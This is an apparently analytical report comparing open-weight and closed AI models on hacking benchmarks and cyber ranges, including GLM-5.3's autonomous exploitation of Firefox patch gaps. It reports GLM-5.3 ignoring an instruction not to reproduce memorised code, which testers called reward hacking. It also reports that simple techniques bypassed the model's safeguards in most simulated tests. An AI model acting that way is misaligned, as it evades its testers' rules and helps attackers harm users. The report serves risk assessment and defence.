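At these prices, $1,000 would pay for about 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 with V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers who can try many targets and equally help defenders who have a lot of software to check. But these costs cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they are a poor guide to the cost of harder ones. They are also based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. Someone running a model privately would pay for hardware and electricity instead.

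### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent of them, fewer than the closed models. Opus 4.8 solved 48.4 percent, Anthropic's Mythos Preview 65.6 percent and GPT-5.5 70.5 percent. CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro would have solved about 32 percent of the full set.

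To combine results from several hacking benchmarks, including the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then chooses the scores that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Another 400 points of ability would multiply its odds by ten, raising that chance to 91 percent. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about four months.

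The method can compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's hacking ability. This is a simplification, because in the 2025 results gpt-oss scored higher than Opus 4 on Cybench and much lower on CVE-Bench.

### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of the lag on hacking tests range from four to seven months. The most recent is Epoch AI's October estimate, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

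| Source and test | Open-weight model | Closest closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

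Part of the difference comes from the tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed further on cyber ranges, such as The Last Ones, than on short tasks. In a cyber range, a model has to carry out a long attack. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

Epoch AI's figure also covers a newer model and a tougher comparison. Mantell and Stewart give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview, also released in April, scored 165. The two April models were among the largest advances AISI had recorded. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models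 would repeat those advances, but by October the best of them had nearly done so on Epoch's index.

The two organisations may also count the months differently. AISI measures from one model's release to the other's, while Mantell and Stewart describe where closed models were six to seven months before October. GLM-5.3 was available by mid-September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed it then and found it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Counting from its release would take about a month off Epoch's figure.

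Some estimates rest on little data. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of Epoch's scores come from only a few tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment, but the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

The usual methods also have biases that work in opposite directions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of general ability, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. CAISI's CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are both public, so if the same bias applies to hacking, the true lag could be longer than CAISI's results imply. Testers who reach open-weight models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, which would make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

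Estimates of the lag in general ability are a poor substitute for these figures. Epoch AI finds that the general lag has averaged four months since January 2026, which is shorter than its estimate for hacking. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability, longer than the five months AISI found on short hacking tasks.

A lag in months also does not measure how much less an open-weight model can do. A six-month lag makes little difference if closed models barely improved in that time, but it can matter a great deal after a sudden advance. By October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171 on Epoch's index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models have since solved its hardest cyber range.

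Attackers may also get a capability earlier or later than the release dates suggest. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three delays: the lag between releases, the time a particular group needs to obtain a good enough substitute, and the time it needs to use that substitute in an attack. A criminal group with stolen access to a closed model might not have to wait for an open one. A group without technical staff might take months to set up a model it could download today.

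### What short tasks leave out

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats 50 capture-the-flag tasks as a meaningful proxy for offensive uplift. Beam's developer found it competent at standard exploitation but unable to carry out difficult attacks from start to finish. Overall, it was about as capable as comparable open-weight models. These results are useful, but they leave out much of what determines whether a real attack succeeds.

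A contest task gives the model a target that is known to have a usable flaw, while a real attacker has to choose among systems that may have none. Suppose a model can exploit 40 percent of the flaws of a certain kind, but only one system in 20 has such a flaw. The model would break into 2 percent of systems picked at random and spend most of its effort on systems without the flaw. Cheap models reduce the cost of that search but don't make each attempt more likely to work.

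Contest tasks also rarely penalise a model for being detected. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five averages four failures per success, and on a monitored network any failure could alert the defenders.

A score does not show how much of the success came from the people who built the harness. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a system that scored nine out of nine with assistance and zero out of nine by itself. The assisted version took months of design work and specialist knowledge of software flaws. Few ordinary attackers have those skills, but they may not need them to get more out of weaker models, because a harness is software that one skilled person can build and share. The work can also be partly automated. AgentFlow pairs an open-weight model with an automated search for better harnesses, and the paper credits the harness with much of AgentFlow's performance.

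## Turning known flaws into working attacks

Capture-the-flag tasks contain flaws put there for contestants to find. Ordinary software also has flaws, which developers often publish together with a fix. Somebody still has to write an exploit to turn a published flaw into an attack. In the summer of 2026, an open-weight model became able to write such exploits for web browsers, which are among the most heavily protected kinds of software.

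### From a flaw to control of a computer

If a program sets aside space for a 20-character name but never checks the length, a longer name overwrites the adjacent memory and the program crashes. The crash is usually just a nuisance, because the program can restart. At the next stage, the attacker can read or change chosen parts of the program's memory, which may expose passwords. The attacker then tries to control which instruction the program runs next. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

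The final stage matters most because the attacker is no longer limited to what the flawed program was built to do, and can copy files, install ransomware or attack other computers on the same network. An exploit that stops halfway may only crash the program. Modern software has protections meant to keep a crash from leading to anything worse, so each stage tends to take more skill than the one before.

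Browsers also run code from web pages in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that keeps the code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker who controls everything inside the sandbox often needs a second flaw to get out.

### What CyberGym and ExploitBench measure

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, covers the first stage. It contains 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in 188 software projects, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) by the technology company noze. The model has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw, and a monitoring tool checks whether it did. The model does not have to find a new flaw or gain control of anything.

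CyberGym scores depend heavily on how much the model is told about the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a closed model, solved 3.45 percent of the tasks with the least information and 17.12 percent with the most. A score therefore means little unless the tester reports which level of information the model had.

Triggering a crash is also much easier than finding a useful flaw. In CyberGym, models searching for new flaws triggered 759 crashes, from which manual checking confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

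ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers all the stages. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix for the flaw, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves. Arbitrary code execution earns all 16. A model's score is the percentage of available points it earns.

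This average can hide the most important difference between two models, which is whether they can take control of the program. A model that earned about 5 of the 16 points on every task would score about 32 percent without ever doing so. A model that achieved arbitrary code execution on 13 tasks and earned nothing on the other 28 would have about the same score but be far more dangerous.

### From no complete exploits to several

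UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks. The leading closed models, which the two institutes tested with outer safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

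Kimi K3 might still be able to write a complete exploit despite scoring zero out of 41, because a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about one time in 20. But the gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models was far too large to be due to chance.

The gap narrowed quickly. On 14 August, 22 days after the joint assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On CyberGym it scored 84.5 percent, slightly above the 83.8 percent that Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 scored at launch.

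GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym meant that, by August, the best open-weight model had caught up with closed ones at triggering known flaws, but it still trailed them at writing exploits. According to noze, Z.ai also published results for ExploitGym, a third benchmark, which has 869 tasks. Given two hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 and GLM-5.2 solved 29. Among closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 181 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216, about twice as many as GLM-5.3.

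Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training. Axios reported that some of this training was practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments. OpenAI had tried something similar with gpt-oss in 2025 and gained almost nothing, but Z.ai's result shows that skilled developers can sometimes make an existing model much better at hacking without building a larger one. An attacker with a copy of the weights might not do as well, because Z.ai knows its own model and training methods better than an outsider would.

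Two government bodies soon checked Z.ai's scores independently. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. The model averaged about 9.8 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, or 61 percent. This figure counts the best of three attempts at each task, which helps explain why it is higher than Z.ai's.

### A harness that hid the model's ability

The other check came from Japan's AI Safety Institute. On 2 October, after comparing GLM-5.2 with two Claude models, the institute had reported that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 in the same way, but its first result was badly wrong: an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 of the model it replaced. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes what had happened.

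In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring. The institute changed three harness settings, which controlled whether the model was in reasoning mode and could see its own earlier reasoning as it worked. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose from 0.61 to 8.34. The institute changed all three at once, so it could not tell which mattered most.

| ExploitBench score (%) | Weights | CAISI, alone or with UK AISI | Japan's institute, after the changes |
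|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 and 24 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32 | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | Not tested |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | About 61 (best of three) | 52.1 |

GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 tasks in the Japanese test, with one attempt per task. On an eighth, it gained control of which instruction ran next. Opus 4.8 got that far on one task and GLM-5.2 on none. The 41 attempts with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 in total, or about $97 per complete exploit.

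A better harness can close the gap to closed models for some open-weight models but not others. The changes took GLM-5.3 from far behind Opus 4.8 to well ahead, but the same changes raised GLM-5.2 only from 2.80 to 3.37 points, closing about a quarter of its gap to Opus 4.8. They revealed an ability that GLM-5.3 already had and GLM-5.2 mostly lacked. The weaker models in Tang and colleagues' tests had also gained little from a better harness.

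The comparison was also uneven because the Opus 4.8 score came from the institute's earlier test, and Opus 4.8 might have improved with a better harness too. In CAISI's tests, which used a different set-up, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent, about five points higher than in the Japanese test but well below GLM-5.3's 52.1 percent. So GLM-5.3's lead is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

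The Japanese institute noticed its mistake because the new model implausibly did worse than the old one. If GLM-5.3 had scored 3 points instead of 0.61, the institute might have missed the error and repeated its reassuring conclusion of 2 October.

### Anthropic's analysis and its interests

Anthropic published its own analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In it, Fasano and colleagues compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders since April, through Project Glasswing. The blogger Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2 percent), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7 percent). These rates are too close for the test to show which model is better.

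A second test had 100 tasks that used flaws in open-source software. GLM-5.3 took control of the program 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic saw this as crossing a threshold, although the numbers are small.

One of its researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

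Fasano and colleagues then found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but never got past those of the protected Claude models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments think open-weight models are dangerous and poorly protected. It also chose the tests. However, its findings on capability agree with those of organisations that do not sell models. The Japanese institute's rate of complete exploits, 7 in 41 (17 percent), is consistent with Anthropic's 12 percent given the small number of tasks.

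The comparison of safeguards has less independent support, and it matters less than one might think from the figures. Claude's defences include filters on Anthropic's own service, whereas anyone running GLM-5.3 privately can remove its refusals for about $1,200, according to Vonk. The bypass rate matters mainly for people who lack the skill or money to run such a large model themselves and so must use a company's hosted version.

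GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models when it matched Mythos Preview, which was already five months old. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, according to jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*. Now that a model has reached the maximum score, the benchmark can no longer show how much further the best closed models have advanced, though it can still show how quickly open-weight models are catching up.

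### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser that about 200 million people use. Its developer, Mozilla, publishes security fixes in the browser's source code before it releases the version that contains them. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). Anyone who recognises a security fix learns about a flaw that is still present in users' browsers. This period of exposure, called the patch gap, lasts until users have installed the new version.

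At the end of October, Ament, Edelman and Barry reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. They gave it a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. They first told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. It then worked by itself for up to 48 hours in an offline test environment, deciding which changes were security fixes and which flaws to use.

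To succeed, GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that read a file on the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded, without the visitor clicking on anything. The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

The task did not require the model to run arbitrary programs on the visitor's computer, but an attacker who can read files there can steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep the visitor logged in to websites. These may be enough to get into the visitor's accounts.

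#### How much people helped

Mantell and Stewart write that the model did this "without human input". That describes each run after the opening instruction, but people chose the goal, wrote the instruction, built the test environment and ran preliminary experiments. Six attacks at $1,000 each account for only about $6,000 of the more than $100,000 that Epoch spent on the Firefox work.

An attacker starting from nothing would have to repeat some of that preparation, so the first exploit would cost more than $1,000. They could skip the parts that served only research, such as reconstructing what was public on each past release date. After that, each new version would be cheap to attack, so $1,000 is a better estimate for later attacks than for the first. The attacker could also share or sell the set-up.

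The researchers presented the work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Neither the model nor any of the companies hosting it, including Z.ai, refused or stopped them. An attacker who states no malicious purpose might not need to remove the model's safeguards, as with GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

#### Where the model failed

Finding a fix was rarely enough to produce a working attack. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 could read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model had to work out why its attempts crashed, give up on several approaches and add further stages.

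For the most recent versions, it also needed an unpublished flaw. The model found this flaw again in every attempt, according to Cornelißen. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

The extra flaw makes the result more worrying in one way, because the model did more than work backwards from a fix. But the six successes are not independent evidence, because several relied on the same unpublished flaw and three of the six versions were small updates to the other three. Ament and colleagues expect attacks on Firefox to be more difficult with that flaw gone, and they have not shown that GLM-5.3 can break into Firefox 159.

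GLM-5.3 also failed against Chrome, even though Epoch spent about another $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, so they do not treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. They mention Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had promising early scores and whose weights were due in early November. The failure does show that GLM-5.3 could not break into every leading browser for a few thousand dollars.

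#### What a short patch gap is worth

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix is public for seven days before users receive it, an attacker who needs 48 hours to write an exploit has five days left to use it, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half. Halving the wait to three and a half days would cut the slower attacker's time from five days to a day and a half, or by 70 percent, so shipping fixes even modestly faster could help considerably. Attackers have more time against people who delay installing updates.

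Ament and colleagues also recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and stagger fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine. Private source code offers only partial protection. Anthropic has shown that its closed Mythos model can work out flaws from updates to Windows, whose source code is not public. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do that.

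### Are the flaws too convenient?

Critics of exploit benchmarks can object that someone has already done much of the work for the model. The model knows that a usable flaw exists, as in capture-the-flag tasks, and on ExploitBench it can also tell from the fix where to look.

The benchmark's flaws are also public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them, or even exploits for them. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute says its test could not distinguish between recalling a solution and working one out.

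It is also not always clear which flaw a model exploited. ExploitBench measured how many of the milestones each model reached involved the flaw that the task was about. The share ranged from 36.4 to 83.1 percent depending on the model, according to noze, and the models reached the rest through other flaws. Those other flaws would be just as useful to an attacker, but exploiting them is weak evidence that a model could break into an up-to-date program, because an old version of V8 may contain many flaws that later versions do not.

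Epoch's experiment answers much of this objection. Nobody told GLM-5.3 which flaw to use, and it had to pick out the security fixes from among routine changes. It could not have memorised the fixes, because Mozilla published them in September and October, after Z.ai released the model in August. Real attackers have access to the same fixes, so a benchmark that supplies the fix is realistic for attacks on the patch gap, although it doesn't test whether the model can recognise that a fix matters.

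The objection is stronger for the rest of the target, because ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, without the sandbox and other protections of a complete browser. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of 41 flaws under those conditions, but in Epoch's tests it could not break into Chrome, which contains V8, with $100,000 of computing. Epoch used newer flaws, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the missing protections are an obvious part of the explanation. A high score on ExploitBench is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can compromise a well-defended product.

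Many other products have weaker defences and slower updates than Chrome. Cornelißen reports that Epoch's researchers were especially worried about internet routers and phone operating systems, whose updates often take weeks or months to reach users. If a fix for a router is public for 60 days before people install it, an attacker who needs 48 hours to write an exploit has 58 days left to use it.

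## Multi-step attacks on simulated networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one computer, which is often not the one they want. A thief after a company's customer records might start on a receptionist's laptop, then have to work out what else is on the network, collect passwords and move from machine to machine until they reach one that can open the records. Researchers test whether a model can do this by itself on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

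### What a range adds to single tasks

Experts build a range by arranging simulated computers, services and security flaws so that each stage of an attack depends on the one before. The model starts with access to one point on the network and must find its own way to the target. This requires it to plan, remember what it has learned about each machine, and notice when an approach has failed. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentCyberRange* that public benchmarks mostly cover isolated skills, and that few researchers have access to open, reproducible networks with many machines.

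Length alone makes an attack difficult. If a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps and cannot retry, it will complete all of them about 3 percent of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). Improving to 95 percent per step would raise that to 19 percent. But if the 90 percent model can recognise a failure and retry once with the same chance of success, it will get past each step 99 percent of the time and complete the attack about 72 percent of the time. The ability to recover from mistakes can therefore raise the completion rate more than better technique does.

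### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Models usually get ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, 40 times the limit for AISI's short tasks.

| Model | Weights | Average step reached | Full completions | Cost of a full-length run |
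|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None reported | $46 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 in 10 | — |
| Opus 4.5 | Closed | About 11 | None reported | $85 |
| Leading closed models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the best two | — |

The costs are calculated for a model that uses all 100 million tokens at its developer's advertised price, so an attempt that succeeds early would cost less. If a run with Kimi K3 cost as much as one with Opus 4.5, one success in ten would mean a cost of about $850 per completed attack.

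Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the leading closed models. One of its ten attempts reached step 32, but the average across all ten was step 17, so the other nine averaged about step 15. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Kimi K3's rate runs from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent.

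Completion rates can change between versions of the same model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and a newer version completed it in six of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The article reports three completions of The Last Ones by GPT-5.5, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two.

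Kimi K3 is also hard to run privately. Even at half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about eighteen graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The much weaker gpt-oss-120b needs only one. A criminal group could rent the hardware for Kimi K3 or use a hosting company, but few individuals could run the model at home.

A model can score well on short tasks and still do poorly on a simulated network. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated network. Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model seven months older than V4-Pro, and it was not among the best at hacking even at release. A full-length run with V4-Pro cost $1.19, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts could be worthwhile if the model had even a small chance of finishing and nobody noticed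 the failures.

It is often unclear why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI says such a stall could mean that the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or that it could not sustain a long plan. The difference matters because a person with some expertise could help the model past one hard step and then let it continue, whereas a model that keeps losing track of its plan would need constant supervision.

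### Irregular's scenarios

The security research company Irregular found the same weakness in GLM-5.2 using CyScenarioBench, its benchmark of multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model's technical skill on short tasks was comparable to that of three closed models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 often completed the first stage or two of a scenario but never a whole one, and the closed models did better from start to finish.

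Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a whole scenario in Irregular's tests. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every model with a public result scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models first succeeded in early 2026, before Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at interpreting tool output and recovering from failed approaches.

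In a test published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 went further, completing three of 13 scenarios at least once and refusing none (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular used the model exactly as Z.ai had released it. The model moved between machines, coordinated its work across them, and repaired its own tools when they broke.

"At least once" is a generous standard, because one success in many attempts counts as much as success every time. The best closed models were still well ahead. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

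#### Remembered code and broken rules

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had added to open-source programs. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found.

No rule forbade models from relying on their memory of the original code, but this makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that remembers a program can spot an altered line without understanding the code. Most real flaws have been in a program since that part was first written, so the remembered version would contain them too. A high score on planted flaws may therefore exaggerate a model's ability to find unknown ones. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the code is already in the model's memory. Irregular has seen closed models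 do the same thing, so the problem affects their scores as well.

In another set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, or getting the result a test rewards while evading its rules.

These findings cast more doubt on GLM-5.3's flaw-finding scores than on its three completed scenarios. Having memorized a program's code might help with one stage of an attack, but the model still had to get through an unfamiliar network and obtain the target data. A more likely problem with the scenarios is that its training data included accounts of the real incidents behind them. Irregular's results also show that testers cannot assume a model followed the rules it was given. If a test requires a model to avoid setting off alarms, for example,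 the testers need to record any alarms. An attacker would have a similar problem with an agent that ignored an instruction to avoid detection.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US defence and intelligence contractor, relies on the target network's own records to score its Cyber Weapon Index. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 US and Chinese models on two abilities. One score measures how well a model finds flaws in programs without seeing their source code. The other measures how far it gets through seven stages of an attack on a corporate network, both with and without login details supplied in advance. The index is their average:

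index = (flaw-finding score + attack score) ÷ 2

Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos ranked first, with scores of 74 and 86 and an index of 80. Booz Allen initially said that only Mythos could carry out a full attack. But four models gained full control of the network's central account management system, and 17 of the 18 got into the network.

The firm soon added newer models and revised the ranking. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, security blogger Sanabria (2026) interprets the updated charts as showing that Mythos and GPT-6 Astra completed the network attack reliably, while three other models did so occasionally. One of those three was GLM-5.2, which would put an open-weight model among the five that got furthest.

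That is a surprisingly good result for a model that averaged step 11 of 32 on The Last Ones and completed none of Irregular's scenarios. Booz Allen's network may have been easier, and having login details in half the tests would have helped. The harness may also have helped. Booz Allen says that harnesses can greatly increase a model's hacking ability, and according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, an inexpensive one was enough to upset the firm's ranking. The index is therefore better evidence that an open-weight model can sometimes complete such an attack than of exactly how that model ranks against others.

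Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the results. It sells cybersecurity and AI services to the US government, and in its report the firm urges the government to speed up the use of AI agents for attack and defence. Alarming results support that case, as does the word "weapon" in the index's name. But the firm also published the less alarming finding that nine frontier models all scored zero when they looked for a real flaw they had not seen before in a large, widely used piece of software.

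Sanabria criticises the index for leaving out costs, since even a five-figure bill might deter ordinary criminals. Cost appears to be a much smaller obstacle on a range like The Last Ones, where a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, according to AISI. Sanabria notes that Booz Allen expects every model to do extremely well on both halves of the index within six months. Booz Allen is an interested party, and the zero scores on the unseen flaw are a reason to doubt its forecast for flaw-finding.

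### Zero Energy

The best closed models are now tested on Zero Energy, a much harder range. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted for the attacker to find, and its security controls are stronger.

| Model (all closed) | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
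|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The median time and median cost both fell by more than 60 percent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

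AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers should not be able to get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra an unintended foothold, which weakens the claim that it found its whole route through a properly secured network. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same foothold, the error alone did not make the range easy. GLM-5.3 would probably fail too, since it is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits.

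### How closely ranges resemble real networks

AISI's ranges, including The Last Ones, start after the attacker has got into the network. Getting in can be the hardest part of an attack on a well-run organisation, although criminals can often buy stolen login details. Completing The Last Ones shows what a model can do once it has access, but not that it can gain access itself.

The Last Ones also has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. If defenders on a monitored network had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, an attacker would get past them about 19 percent of the time. Assuming the defenders had no other effect on the attack, a model that succeeds in seven of ten undefended attempts would succeed in about 14 percent of defended ones, and a model that succeeds in one of ten, as Kimi K3 does, would succeed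 in about 2 percent. The real figures could be lower, because each retry would give defenders another chance to stop the attack.

Models may also be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on short simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 percent. On evasion tasks they scored 52 and 51 percent, even though GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones.

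RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. It warns that ranges of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be too easy to distinguish between strong models, as capture-the-flag tasks nearly are already. Tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive to run, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

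Ranges can also understate the danger. A real attacker could step in when a model gets stuck. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on progress left by a different model. An organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in could therefore be easier to attack the second time than a range that is reset for every run.

The Last Ones most closely resembles the network of a small organisation with outdated software and nobody watching for intruders. After Kimi K3 completed it once, UK AISI / CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems on its own if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. Such targets are common. Sanabria says that most companies that attackers break into run Microsoft systems on a "flat" network, one without internal barriers. In that respect they are easier targets than The Last Ones, which has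 four separate sections.

Zero Energy roughly resembles the network of a company that has configured its systems carefully but does not monitor them at night or at weekends. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would fit into a single night, and its median run into a weekend. A bank or power company with a round-the-clock security team is a very different target.

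## Use of the models in real attacks and real defence

Hackers have used open-weight models in attacks on governments and companies, and defenders have used them to find flaws and to investigate a break-in. Far less is known about the attacks than about the defensive uses, but the available evidence on attacks broadly fits the test results, in which models did well on single tasks but often failed to finish a whole operation.

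### Why misuse is hard to see

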